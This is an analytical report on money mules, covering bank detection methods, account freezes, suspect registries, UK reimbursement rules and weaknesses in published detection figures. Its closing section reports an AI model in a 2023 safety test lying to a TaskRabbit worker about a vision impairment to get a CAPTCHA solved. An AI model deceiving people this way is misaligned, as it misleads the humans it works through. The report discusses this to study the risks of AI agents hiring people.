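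Since October 2025, Singapore has partially restricted the banking, phone and digital-identity services of people whom the authorities have warned, fined, prosecuted or convicted for mule offences, and of some still under investigation. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Proportion of Arrested Scam-Related Money Mules Who Were Unwitting Accomplices* (2025), people under these restrictions can still receive wages and benefits, and can withdraw or transfer money at a branch. This would make an account much less useful to a remote controller but still let the student pay her rent.

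The bank can also phone the student. A deceived mule may send the bank her recruiter's messages, but a paid one can warn the controller as soon as the call ends.

When a bank reports a case to the authorities, it reaches people who can demand records from other banks and phone companies. EU law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. This stops a mule from passing on a warning, but it also leaves honest customers without an explanation. In Britain, a project that combines data from banks and law enforcement produced more than 100 intelligence reports for law enforcement in a year, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. One intelligence report may cover a whole network, so this number doesn't show how many mule accounts investigators examined.

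The person who received the £900 is probably another mule. Westmore and Owen found that three digital firms received 38% of the money that left Lloyds mule accounts by Faster Payments, and that one of them received 20%. This concentration should help, because a bank could arrange a fast route for enquiries to a few firms. But some of the money went to providers that rent out their banking licence and systems to other companies. Those companies deal with the account holders, so investigators have an extra firm to ask. Cash withdrawals can break the trail. Westmore and Owen call reconstructing the path of a single fraud "an almost impossible task" and recommend studying the flows in bulk.

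Victims also take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, according to a Bank of Thailand official quoted in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). By then, little of the money is likely to be left in the mule's account. British banks whose customers had sent scam payments recovered only 16% of the value of claims eligible for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator.

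Logins may be a better lead than payments, because the money moves on to more fronts, while a login comes from whoever is operating the account. If the phone that opens the student's account also opens eleven others, the bank has probably found someone who runs mules. It still has to connect the phone to a person, and the SIM card may be in another front's name. A bank sees only its own logins, so it would miss a controller who uses one account at each of twelve banks.

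British payment firms told Frontier that they don't share more data because the benefits appear only when most firms take part, small firms face high costs relative to the benefits, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

Even the person with twelve accounts may not be the fraudster. The National Crime Agency reports that many organised crime groups pay separate networks to launder their money.

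Questioning the front can also fail to identify who is in control. Yap Ching Gun, a 23-year-old Malaysian, collected cash in Singapore from an elderly victim of a fake investment scheme. According to the Singapore Police Force's *First Money Mule To Be Caned For Involvement In Investment Scam* (2026), an unknown person recruited him on Telegram, and he gave the money to a man he didn't know. Even if he cooperated fully, he might have had little more than a username and a description to offer.

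RUSI's *Whack-a-Mule*, a commentary from 2019, adds that arrested mules may fear retribution if they talk. The money is an easier target than the recruiter, because British courts can confiscate money in an account if it is more likely than not to be criminal, whereas prosecutors must prove a recruiter's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2019 the National Crime Agency sought to freeze £3.6 million in 95 accounts, mostly held by overseas students, but did not disclose whether this had helped it find any recruiters. The commentary also says that recruitment happened mainly through existing social contacts, and a mule recruited by a friend can at least name the friend.

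### How many mule cases reach a recruiter

The European Money Mule Action, a recurring operation by police forces, Europol and banks, publishes counts of both mules and recruiters. The 2017 figures below come from EUbusiness' *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017). Later figures come from the European Banking Federation (2021) and from the federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

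| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters or organisers identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 766 | 59 | 13 | 159 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

A single recruiter may have hired hundreds of the mules, and police may have found some recruiters by other means, so the 2023 figures don't mean that one mule case in 23 led to a recruiter. The table doesn't show a reliable trend either, because the operations differed in length and in the number of countries involved.

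Police may also identify a recruiter without arresting them. RUSI notes that the reported results of the 2018 operation included the arrest of 168 mules but only the "identification" of 140 recruiters.

Singapore's figures have a similar gap. Police there investigated more than 3,500 mules and scammers in the first half of 2025. Sim (2025) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* that joint operations with foreign forces dismantled eight scam syndicates in the same period. She did not say whether any of the mule cases had led police to the syndicates.

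Sometimes the recruiter works at the bank. TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026) reproduces an Indian finance ministry answer about the arrest of eight bank employees for allegedly sourcing mule accounts. In such cases, the bank could check whether the same employee opened many of the accounts, without the mules' cooperation.

Nobody seems to have published the share of mule cases that lead to a recruiter, let alone to a controller. A police force could calculate this share by recording, for each mule it investigates, whether it identified a recruiter or a controller.

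### Freezing accounts and the customers caught by mistake

Banks can still recover stolen money without finding the controller. But the further they follow it, the more likely they are to reach honest people, because mules also make ordinary purchases. If the mule's account is the first layer of the trail and each account sends money to three new ones, the ninth layer contains 6,561 accounts.

Thailand froze accounts along the money trail in this way, and in September 2025 many shopkeepers and street vendors couldn't use their money. Some stopped accepting transfers, and people queued at cash machines. Bank of Thailand official Daranee Saejoo told Khaosod English that the authorities had to freeze accounts broadly because criminals had so much time to move the money before victims reported it.

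Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* reports that the authorities were flagging an average of 10,000 accounts a week that month. After 100 complaints to a hotline, they unfroze only 11 accounts immediately, because they could not verify the others quickly enough. These figures don't show how many of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent people.

Thai banks then agreed to hold only the suspect sum and to release innocent customers' money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later said payment habits had returned to normal by October, after the panic.

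India has had the same problem for longer. When a victim reports a fraud, a national system traces the money from account to account and marks it for the banks to hold. *Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi that lost access to more than 1.35 million rupees. The marked payments, at the ninth and tenth layers of the trail, were an advance from a genuine client and a transfer from the firm's own account. The bank referred the firm to a police officer in another state, who didn't answer.

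In January 2026 the home ministry told police and banks to hold only the disputed sum in most cases. For frauds below 50,000 rupees, banks should lift the hold after 90 days unless a court has ordered otherwise. Kushwaha, a lawyer who represents people in these disputes, welcomes the change but points out that customers still get no notice and larger holds have no fixed time limit.

Courts have also intervened. In the Delhi High Court's *Tanmay Maini versus State, NCT of Delhi* (2026), a man had lost the use of his whole account over a disputed 21,674 rupees. In another case, the Delhi High Court (2026) unfroze a business's accounts, except for a limited sum, because nobody had accused or suspected the business. SCC Online (2026) reports a stricter ruling that police need a magistrate's order to freeze any suspected criminal money. In August, India's Supreme Court gave the central bank four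 weeks to write a standard procedure for mule accounts, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026).

Holding only the disputed sum seems right for accounts far down the trail, because the victim has no claim to the rest of the money and a shopkeeper whose account is affected can go on trading. It works less well for the mule's own account, because the controller can keep using it for the next theft.

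### Sharing lists of suspects between banks

A mule who loses one account can try to open another elsewhere, so banks benefit from sharing information about their cases. India's home ministry launched its Suspect Registry in September 2024 for this purpose. NDTV reports that by 30 June 2026 the registry had given participating institutions details of 3.2 million accounts that had received money directly from victims, and that the institutions had declined transactions worth 257 billion rupees.

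According to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026), the list had about 2.7 million accounts by 31 January 2026, and declined transactions stood at 95 billion rupees. In five months, the number of accounts had risen by less than a fifth, while the value of declined transactions had almost tripled. This may be because more institutions started using the list, or because they began to block larger payments.

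The 257 billion rupees may overstate the money kept from criminals, because a payment that a scammer tries three times could be counted three times, and some of the payments may have been honest. The government gives no error rate, but each percentage point of error would mean about 32,000 wrongly listed accounts.

A shared list also makes mistakes harder to escape. Draft Thai rules would suspend a mule's accounts at every bank and bar the person from opening new ones, according to Thairath. That should stop a willing mule from changing banks, but it would also leave a wrongly listed customer with nowhere to receive wages. Singapore's partial restrictions avoid this problem. India could test its list by investigating a random sample of the accounts on it and counting the mistakes.

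### Making the receiving bank share the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund eligible victims who are tricked into making a payment within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that receives the money pays half of the refund. Before then, the victim's bank might refund the victim under a voluntary code, but the bank that held the mule's account usually had little to lose when scam money arrived.

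Frontier estimates that losses to these scams over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had been receiving the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut theirs at all.

We should expect this pattern if the rule worked, since the worst firms faced the largest new bills. One of them told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with weak controls might have caught up anyway, and unusually bad results tend to improve by chance, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than half at all five.

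Banks also refunded victims a larger share of all the money lost to these scams after the change, 65% compared with 54% before. The 88% reported by the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) for the first 18 months is the share of *eligible* losses refunded.

The main doubt about the benefit is that some of the fraud may have moved abroad. Scam payments to accounts abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the whole £39 million rise was fraud that had moved abroad, the net fall would be £34 million. That is less than the estimated £44 million to £56 million more that firms spend each year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Frontier's higher estimate of the fall, £91 million, assumes that scams that victims are slow to report fell by as much as other scams. On that estimate, the net fall would be £52 million, and the rule would roughly break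 even.

Those calculations are pessimistic, because some of the foreign fraud would probably have happened anyway and domestic fraud might otherwise have grown. The foreign figures also date scams by when banks closed the claims rather than when the scams happened. Still, the rule's net benefit is less certain than the 21% fall suggests. None of the calculations includes the harm to honest customers from delayed payments or blocked accounts, though Frontier found little evidence that it was serious.

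The rule gives banks a strong reason to get rid of mules but not to find out who runs them. A bank that drives a controller to a competitor saves as much money as one that helps the police arrest him. The rule also splits the refund only between the victim's bank and the bank that receives the victim's payment, so a bank that holds the next mule's account pays nothing. Frontier found that firms had done less to stop stolen money moving on than to stop it arriving.

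### Punishing people who lend or sell accounts

Singapore changed its law because it could rarely convict mules. In *On the Computer Misuse Act and the Corruption, Drug Trafficking*, Lim, an opposition MP, cites home ministry figures showing that police investigated more than 19,000 mules between 2020 and 2022 but fewer than 250 cases ended in prosecution. The ministry said it was hard to prove that mules had intended to help criminals. Lim asked how many of the remaining cases had failed for other reasons.

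New offences that took effect in February 2024 seem to have made it easier to prosecute people who hand over bank accounts or digital-identity logins. Of the 3,500 mules and scammers investigated in the first half of 2025, police had charged more than 500 by October. That is about 14%, compared with 1.3% before, although the newer figure includes scammers as well as mules. We can't tell from these figures whether fewer people now become mules.

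Since 30 December 2025, courts have also been able to sentence mules to up to 12 strokes of the cane, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). Scammers and recruiters face a mandatory minimum of six strokes. Yap, the cash courier, was the first to receive the new punishment. He was sentenced to one stroke and seven months in prison for his part in a loss of about S$8,200.

Members of parliament objected that many mules are poor or young. Sim, the minister who closed the debate, replied that hardship doesn't justify helping scammers, but said caning is optional for mules because some are much guiltier than others. Courts can also be lenient with mules who cooperate, which could encourage them to name their recruiters. This doesn't help someone like Yap, who may not have known any recruiter's name.

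Singapore Law Watch describes a 16-year-old boy who answered an advertisement offering $1,500 for a bank account. He sold three accounts, says he was never paid, and was sentenced to six months in a detention centre for young offenders. More than $100,000 had passed through the accounts. He probably knew that selling them was wrong, but the recruiter gained far more than he did.

Mules who were deceived have a stronger objection. Singapore's home ministry says police don't intend to charge people who were genuinely tricked. But it says they keep no data on such cases, so outsiders can't check how often police accept a mule's claim of being tricked.

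Sim told parliament that the ministry had taken time to examine whether the 2024 offences deterred people, but she gave no results. It is too early to judge the effect of caning. A fall in convictions wouldn't prove that the penalties deter people, because recruiters might be finding mules whom the police are less likely to catch. Thai officials already say scammers increasingly lure children and teenagers into opening accounts, according to Thairath.

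### Warning likely recruits

Warnings cost less than prosecutions and don't harm innocent customers. The UK government's *Money Mule and Financial Exploitation Action Plan* includes a publicity campaign about recruiters, teaching materials, and guidance to help frontline professionals recognise exploited mules.

Warnings may work on people who don't realise what they are being asked to do. Most people in the Home Office poll didn't recognise a mule's arrangement as illegal, and the translator stopped once a survey happened to describe her job. Warnings will probably do little to stop someone whose partner is threatening her, or someone who already understands the arrangement and wants the money.

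Most campaigns measure the wrong thing. In a survey about Singapore's main anti-scam campaign, 84% of respondents said it had motivated them to take protective measures, according to Sim. But that campaign is mostly about how to avoid losing money to scammers, and people can say they feel motivated without changing what they do. A bank could run a better test by showing a warning about mule recruiters to a random half of its young customers, then comparing how many mule accounts it later confirms in each half.

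### Does mule activity simply move elsewhere?

Kathryn Westmore, quoted in RUSI's *Surge in ‘money mules’ raises concern at UK financial watchdog* (2025), compares tackling mules to whack-a-mole. The rise in scam payments sent abroad from Britain fits this description. The use of debit cards to empty mule accounts might fit it too. Bank experts told Westmore and Owen that they expected this use to increase as controls on transfers tightened.

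BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, claims that something similar is happening in India. According to its July 2026 report, covered in ANI's *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026), money stolen from Indian victims used to go to mule accounts elsewhere in Asia, but the company's data now show a "substantial increase" in transfers to likely mule accounts within India. BioCatch attributes the change to crackdowns on scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

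The claim is plausible but lacks independent evidence. The Suspect Registry's growth doesn't confirm it, because the list would also grow if banks got better at finding existing mules. BioCatch's data could mislead in the same way if the company has gained Indian clients or improved its software. The registry also doesn't show how much stolen money used to go abroad. Indian police could check the claim by using victims' reports from each of the past few years to compare how much of the money went first to a foreign account.

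Even if a response pushes the activity into another country, the controller may steal less while he looks for new mules there. RUSI points out that replacing mules disrupts criminal groups to some extent, and that some cybercriminals complain that their mules are incompetent and unreliable.

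## Working out what share of mules is caught

Closing 10,000 mule accounts catches about 83% of them if there were 12,000 to begin with, but only 5% if there were 200,000. No bank or regulator seems to have published a reliable total, so nobody can calculate recall, the share of mules that banks catch. People quote percentages published by companies and officials as detection rates, but most of these measure something else.

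### Mules missed at application

A common claim is that checks at application miss 75% of mules. It seems to come from Synectics, a company that sells screening tools to banks. *Three quarters of money mules evade early detection*, a Synectics press release on Finextra from late 2024, describes a project with three large British banks. Synectics ran continuous checks on the banks' customer records and concluded that at least 75% of accounts that go on to support muling could go undetected without them.

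This share is the number of mule accounts that the banks' usual checks would have missed, divided by the total number of mule accounts found in the project. Synectics published neither number. The total leaves out any mules that the continuous checks missed too, so the true share missed by the usual checks could be higher.

The press release also says that continuous checks uncover 75% more mule activity, and that they could detect about 285% more mules. These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose the continuous checks bring the number of mules found to 100. If the old checks missed 75 of them, they found 25, so the new total is 300% higher, close to the claimed 285%. But if the new total is only 75% higher, the old checks found about 57 and missed about 43. Perhaps the "75% more" refers to the amount of activity rather than the number of mules, or perhaps somebody confused the two 75% figures.

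The bank with the best results referred 2% of cases to its staff, with what Synectics calls a "false positive rate of just 1.25". If this means 1.25 false alarms for every real mule, about 44% of the referrals were mules. If it means that 1.25% of all cases were false alarms, about 38% were. Either rate would be useful to investigators, but we can't work out from it how many mules the bank missed.

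It is also slightly unfair to say that checks at application "missed" these mules. Synectics found that the median mule account was dormant or in legitimate use for eight months before it was first misused. When the student in the earlier example applied, she had not yet met the man who would buy her login, so even a perfect check would have found nothing.

A guest post on the website of UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says that mules take eight months on average "to be intercepted". The post gives no source, but it also uses the 75% figure, so it probably restates Synectics' results. In the Synectics project, however, the eight months end when the muling *starts*. Synectics doesn't report how long the banks then took to notice, but it does say that mules work fast once active, with about two weeks between the first and third offence.

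Other evidence on timing varies. In Regulation Asia's *Indonesian banks warn mule accounts are bypassing scam controls*, a compliance head describes accounts that become active in the fourth or fifth month, but about 60% of mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old. The banks may have different customers, or Lloyds may have taken longer to identify its mules.

### Mules removed and mules still active

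National Australia Bank removed about 10,000 customer profiles as suspected mules and later confirmed that only 70 belonged to genuine customers, according to BioCatch, whose software the bank used. BioCatch calls this an accuracy rate above 99%.

The 99.3% figure is precision, meaning that about 9,930 of the 10,000 profiles removed were mules. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all mules that NAB found. Precision would be 99.3% whether NAB had 20,000 mules in total and found about half of them, or had 100,000 and found about a tenth.

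Even the precision may be a little too high, because some innocent customers may have moved to another bank without complaining, and NAB would still count them as mules. But NAB restored service to the 70 customers within 24 hours, and an error rate near 0.7% would be very good for a bank that is closing accounts.

BioCatch also describes another large Australian bank that found more than 2,000 mule accounts in a year and flagged one genuine customer for every mule, a precision of about 50%. The two banks' figures don't show that NAB has better detection, because NAB's covers customers it had decided to remove, while the other bank's seems to cover everyone the software flagged.

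A third BioCatch client, in Europe, reported that "detection rates" rose by 54%, but BioCatch doesn't give the starting rate. If the term means recall, the bank can't have started above 65%, because a 54% increase would have taken it past 100%. A rise from 10% to about 15% would also fit.

CYBERA, another company that sells mule data, looks at accounts that banks have failed to stop. Its software poses as a potential victim and talks to scammers until they provide an account for the payment. Recorded Future, which also sells the data, reports in *The Money Mule Solution* that CYBERA collected more than 16,000 mule accounts in 72 countries this way in the second half of 2025.

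Of the accounts CYBERA saw in more than one conversation with scammers, 28% were still active at least 30 days after it first identified them. That percentage leaves out accounts it saw only once, and an account that lasts longer has more chances to appear again. If CYBERA had found 1,000 accounts and seen 300 of them again, the 28% would be 84 accounts, or 8.4% of all those it found. Some of the other 700 might also have been active after a month, but CYBERA would have no evidence of it.

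Other biases make the figure too low. CYBERA starts counting when it first hears of an account, and scammers may have been using it for weeks by then. It also couldn't observe 30 days of activity for an account it first found in mid-December. So we can't tell what share of mule accounts last a month, but some clearly do, since one account came up in 25 separate conversations between September and December.

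### What surveys of banks measure

Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) surveyed 403 American banks and credit unions in late 2025. When asked what they were doing to identify mule accounts, 49% chose "when a loss event occurs" as one of their answers. The report describes them as institutions that "only discover" mule activity after losses occur, but respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, and many of the 49% probably find other mules earlier.

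The same document's claim that 51% of institutions identified mule activity only after losses seems to come from a different question, about accounts that are usually empty when the bank finds them. The figure matches the share of institutions that reported any experience of this, either themselves or among their peers. The document's claim that two-thirds of mule account fraud involves deceived customers appears to rest on the share of institutions that had seen such a case, which counts a bank with one deceived mule the same as a bank with a thousand.

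The survey is more useful for learning which methods banks use:

| Method | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
| Staff review customers when they open accounts | 71% |
| Another institution raises the alarm | 53% |
| Software reviews customers when they open accounts | 36% |
| Real-time screening of outgoing payments | 32% |
| Real-time screening of incoming payments | 28% |

Few institutions screen payments as they arrive, although that is when a bank could first notice stolen money. More than half of the respondents had assets below $1 billion, so the percentages may not describe the banks that hold most American accounts.

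The 2026 survey by the software vendor Incognia, described earlier, also measures opinions rather than the number of mules. According to Biometric Update, 81% of respondents said mule activity had risen in the past year, and 53% said account handovers were harder to detect than many other kinds of fraud. Most also said institutions detect mules reactively, but that doesn't imply that they catch only a small share, because a bank could eventually find all its mules and still lose most of the money.

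### The 194,000 mules that British firms removed

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, published a much larger count in *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025). The FCA reports that 25 firms removed 194,084 money mules between January 2022 and September 2023, or about 9,200 a month. The firms reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database, which Cifas runs for its members.

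The 37% is the share of removed mules that banks reported over the whole 21 months, about 72,000 of 194,084. It measures how often banks tell each other about the mules they find. It can't be recall, because the denominator includes only mules the banks had already caught. The number of different people may also be well below 194,084, since a mule removed by three firms would presumably count three times.

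BioCatch's *Detecting money laundering in the UK and beyond* attributes the removals to all 750 Cifas members, which would mean far fewer removals per firm. The same article says BioCatch's own 257 customers reported nearly 2 million mule accounts in 2024. That number has no denominator either, so it doesn't show whether those customers catch a larger share of their mules.

#### Why most of the mules went unreported

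Before reporting a mule to the database, a firm must have evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal. *DRN 6260862*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision about a customer of the payment firm Revolut, explains that Cifas guidance requires members to speak to customers to find out whether they knew. A bank that removes an unwitting front, such as the translator with the fake employer, should therefore not report her to the database.

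But this doesn't explain all of the gap. One firm reported only 6% of the mules it removed, while some reported more than 66%. Some firms had policies of not reporting small losses, certain age groups, attempted fraud or mules further down the payment trail. The FCA examined a sample of unreported cases and thought nearly a third met the standard of proof. If this were true of all the unreported mules, reporting every case that met the standard would raise the 37% to a little under 60%. The rest would stay off the database because the banks didn't have enough proof.

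Reports also help only if other banks check them. The FCA found just one firm that checked its existing customers against the database in real time. Some others took a long time to notice a new warning about a customer, in one case more than two years.

An earlier review, the FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), found several reasons why banks miss mules or find them late. Some firms concentrated on outgoing payments and monitored incoming ones inadequately. Some had accepted several customers who shared a device for no clear reason. Alerts sometimes didn't go off when a customer met their conditions, and some firms were slow to add rules after spotting a new pattern. The FCA didn't estimate how many mules got through as a result.

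#### What Cifas counts

Cifas publishes the number of mule cases its members file, but it has changed what it counts. The 2022 figures below come from Cifas. Later figures on the older measure come from Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity* (2023) and FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30*. The most recent figures come from Cifas and its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

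| Period | Cases | What Cifas counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly 40,000 | Bank account cases with signs of muling |
| First half of 2023 | 17,286 | Cases with signs of muling |
| 2023 | 37,000 | Bank accounts with signs of muling |
| 2025 | Over 22,000 | Cases in a new money mule category |
| First half of 2026 | Over 13,000 | Cases linked to muling, probably in the new category |

The older figures are fairly close to the FCA's. Cases for all of 2022 and three-quarters of 2023 total about 67,000, compared with the 72,000 mules that the FCA's 25 firms reported over the same period.

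The drop from 37,000 to 22,000 doesn't show that muling fell. In 2025 Cifas introduced a new reason for filing a case, "funds received – money muling", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Before that, Cifas looked for signs of muling in cases filed for other reasons.

The first half of 2025 allows a rough comparison of the older and newer measures. On the older measure, Cifas (2025) reports that filings rose 11% in the first half of 2024, and Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that they fell 17% a year later. If both changes compare the same half of each year, there were about 15,900 cases in the first half of 2025. But Cifas says that the 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026 were 69% more than a year earlier, which implies only about 7,700. The new measure gives about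 half as many cases for the same six months, perhaps because members had only begun to use the category.

This makes the 69% rise hard to interpret. If the 2025 and 2026 figures count the same thing, members filed about 14,000 mule cases in the second half of 2025, so the number has since levelled off or fallen slightly. Mule cases were 30% of all "misuse of facility" cases in the first half of 2026, which puts that wider group at roughly 45,000. It was more than 51,000 a year earlier, according to Cifas' *AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information* (2025). We'd expect this pattern if members were moving cases into the new category. Infosecurity Magazine attributes some of the rise to the new category and some to better detection.

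### The UN's "less than 1%"

People who think money laundering controls fail often say that the authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money. This fifteen-year-old estimate comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a study for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. UN News (2011) announced the figure in October of that year.

Pietschmann and Walker consider about 0.2% to be the likely share of laundered money that is seized. This is the $3.1 billion that 38 countries seized in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available, divided by $1.6 trillion, an estimate of all the money laundered worldwide in 2009.

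Both numbers are uncertain. The researchers combined earlier estimates to get the $1.6 trillion and gave a range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, which would put the share seized between 0.13% and 0.26%. They looked for seizure data in only 62 countries, and more than 80% of the total came from North America. But the missing seizures would have to total about $13 billion, four times the known amount, to raise the share to 1%. "Less than 1%" was therefore probably right in 2011, if the estimate of laundered money was roughly right.

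Nobody should quote it as a current figure, though. The evidence was still poor in 2023, when UN officials estimated that the countries that reported froze or confiscated an average of $12.8 million a year, and asked for more and better data (CND Blog, *CND thematic discussions session 4*, 2023).

The UN estimate is also a poor guide to the share of mules caught. It covers money from all kinds of crime, including drug profits that never pass through a mule's account. A bank that blocks a payment or returns it to the victim has stopped the money without any seizure. The police can also catch a mule after the money has gone, which would raise the share of mules caught but not the share of money seized.

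### Estimating how many mules nobody has found

A bank with two separate lists of mules could estimate what share it has caught by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If 40% do, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

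In an invented example, a bank's monitoring software finds 1,000 mule accounts. A second source, independent of the first, finds 500 at the same bank. 200 accounts appear on both lists.

total mules = first list × second list ÷ accounts on both lists = 1,000 × 500 ÷ 200 = 2,500

The software found 200 of the 500 mules on the second list, so its estimated recall is 40%. The second source found 200 of the software's 1,000, so its estimated recall is 20%. Together the two lists contain 1,300 different accounts, so neither source found about 1,200 of the estimated 2,500 mules. With lists this long, random variation would typically move the estimated total by only about 240 in either direction.

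#### What happens when both lists find the same kind of mule

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more or less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for mules. An account that receives a large payment and empties within minutes is easy to spot with almost any method, while one that handles £160 at a time may escape them all.

Suppose the bank really has 5,000 mules, of whom 1,000 are fast and 4,000 are slow. Both sources are better at finding the fast ones:

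| | Fast mules | Slow mules | All mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| On the first list | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| On the second list | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| On both lists | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The bank sees the same totals as before (1,000, 500 and 200), so it would again estimate 2,500 mules and 40% recall. But there are actually 5,000 mules, so the true recall is 20%.

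The bank can correct this if it knows what makes some mules easier to find. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives 1,000 fast mules (600 × 300 ÷ 180) and 4,000 slow ones (400 × 200 ÷ 20), and both figures are correct. But a bank can only separate mules by features it has thought of. If a third group never appears on either list, no calculation based on the two lists will reveal it.

The bank can also underestimate its recall. If it closes accounts as soon as its software flags them, the second source may never record them. The overlap is then too small, which makes the estimated number of mules too high. Honest customers on the second list can have the same effect. If 100 of the 500 accounts on that list belong to honest customers who are not on the first, the true total is 2,000 and the recall is 50%.

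#### Which lists a British bank could use

The National Fraud Database would be a bad second list, because the mules in it are ones that banks have already found. A bank that compared the mules it had removed with those it had reported to the database would find every reported mule on both lists and calculate a recall of 100%.

The FCA describes a commercial tool that would be somewhat better. It follows stolen money between banks through Faster Payments and alerts each bank to suspected mules. A bank could investigate these alerts, then compare them with the accounts its own software had flagged. But banks often start their own investigations when another bank reports a fraud, and the tool also starts from known frauds. Both lists would therefore tend to miss mules whose victims never complain, and the estimated recall would probably be too high. India's Suspect Registry has the same limitation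 because it relies on victims' reports.

CYBERA's list is more independent of the banks because its information comes from scammers. A bank could take the accounts on the list that it holds and count how many its own software flags without the tip. Staff could still block the accounts immediately while the software scored them from earlier records. This would be a fairly good test for accounts that receive scam payments directly. The bank would learn little about mules who receive the money later, because scammers have no reason to give victims those account details.

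#### Checking a random sample

A bank could also investigate a random sample of the accounts it hasn't flagged. This avoids the problem of overlapping lists, but mules are so rare that the sample has to be very large.

Suppose a bank ranks a million unflagged accounts by a software-generated suspicion score. It investigates 500 of the 10,000 most suspicious and finds 10 mules, which suggests about 200 in that group. It then investigates 500 of the other 990,000 and finds none. A sample of that size could contain no mules even if 0.6% of those 990,000 accounts, or almost 6,000, belonged to mules.

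To be reasonably confident that the larger group contains no more than 200 mules, the bank would have to investigate about 15,000 accounts and find no mules. OCBC's three analysts, who together handle about 100 cases a week, would need almost three years. Several banks could share the work, and a regulator could fund or require it. Investigators would still miss some mules, because a careful front can have a plausible explanation for every payment.

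### Four separate results

A bank can do well on one measure of detection and badly on another. Suppose a bank finds 90% of its mules, each one a day after the first stolen payment arrives. In the Lloyds data that Westmore and Owen analysed, less than 15% of the money was still in the account after a day. If this bank's mules moved money at the same speed, the bank would save less than 14% of the stolen money (90% of 15%), and it might not identify any controllers.

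The table shows what each measure would require and the closest published figure. The British recovery rate and the police figures come from the Frontier study and the European police operation described earlier.

| Measure | What it would require | Closest published figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts found | Mule accounts found ÷ all mule accounts | 194,084 mules removed by 25 British firms in 21 months (FCA) | Nobody knows how many remained |
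| Time to discovery | Time from the first criminal payment until the bank notices | 28% of accounts seen more than once were active after 30 days (CYBERA, a vendor) | Leaves out accounts seen only once, and starts when CYBERA first hears of the account |
| Money stopped | Criminal money blocked or recovered ÷ all criminal money sent to mules | British banks recovered 16% of the value of eligible scam claims | Leaves out payments blocked in advance and frauds that nobody reported |
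| Controllers reached | Mule cases that identify a controller ÷ all mule cases investigated | 474 recruiters and 10,759 mules identified in a 2023 police operation | A recruiter may not be the controller, and police may have found some recruiters without a mule's help |

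## AI agents that hire people or use their accounts

In every case so far, the controller was a person or a group of people. An AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments, can also hire strangers or use somebody's account. A fraudster who has an agent post his job advertisements is still the controller, and the agent only saves him time. But if an agent with a harmless task decides by itself to rent a stranger's bank account, no human chose to recruit that stranger as a front.

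People often cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early example of an AI acting on its own. OpenAI described the test in March 2023, in the safety document it published with the model. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

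Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a safety group, set up most of this. They gave the model its goal and suggested TaskRabbit, and one of them operated the site for it because it couldn't browse the web. The model came up with the lie itself, but hiring someone was largely the researchers' decision.

### Job posts on RentAHuman

Three years later, AI agents can hire people without a researcher acting for them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets people and agents post jobs. Workers apply, and the site holds the employer's payment until the employer approves the work. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 posts publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch.

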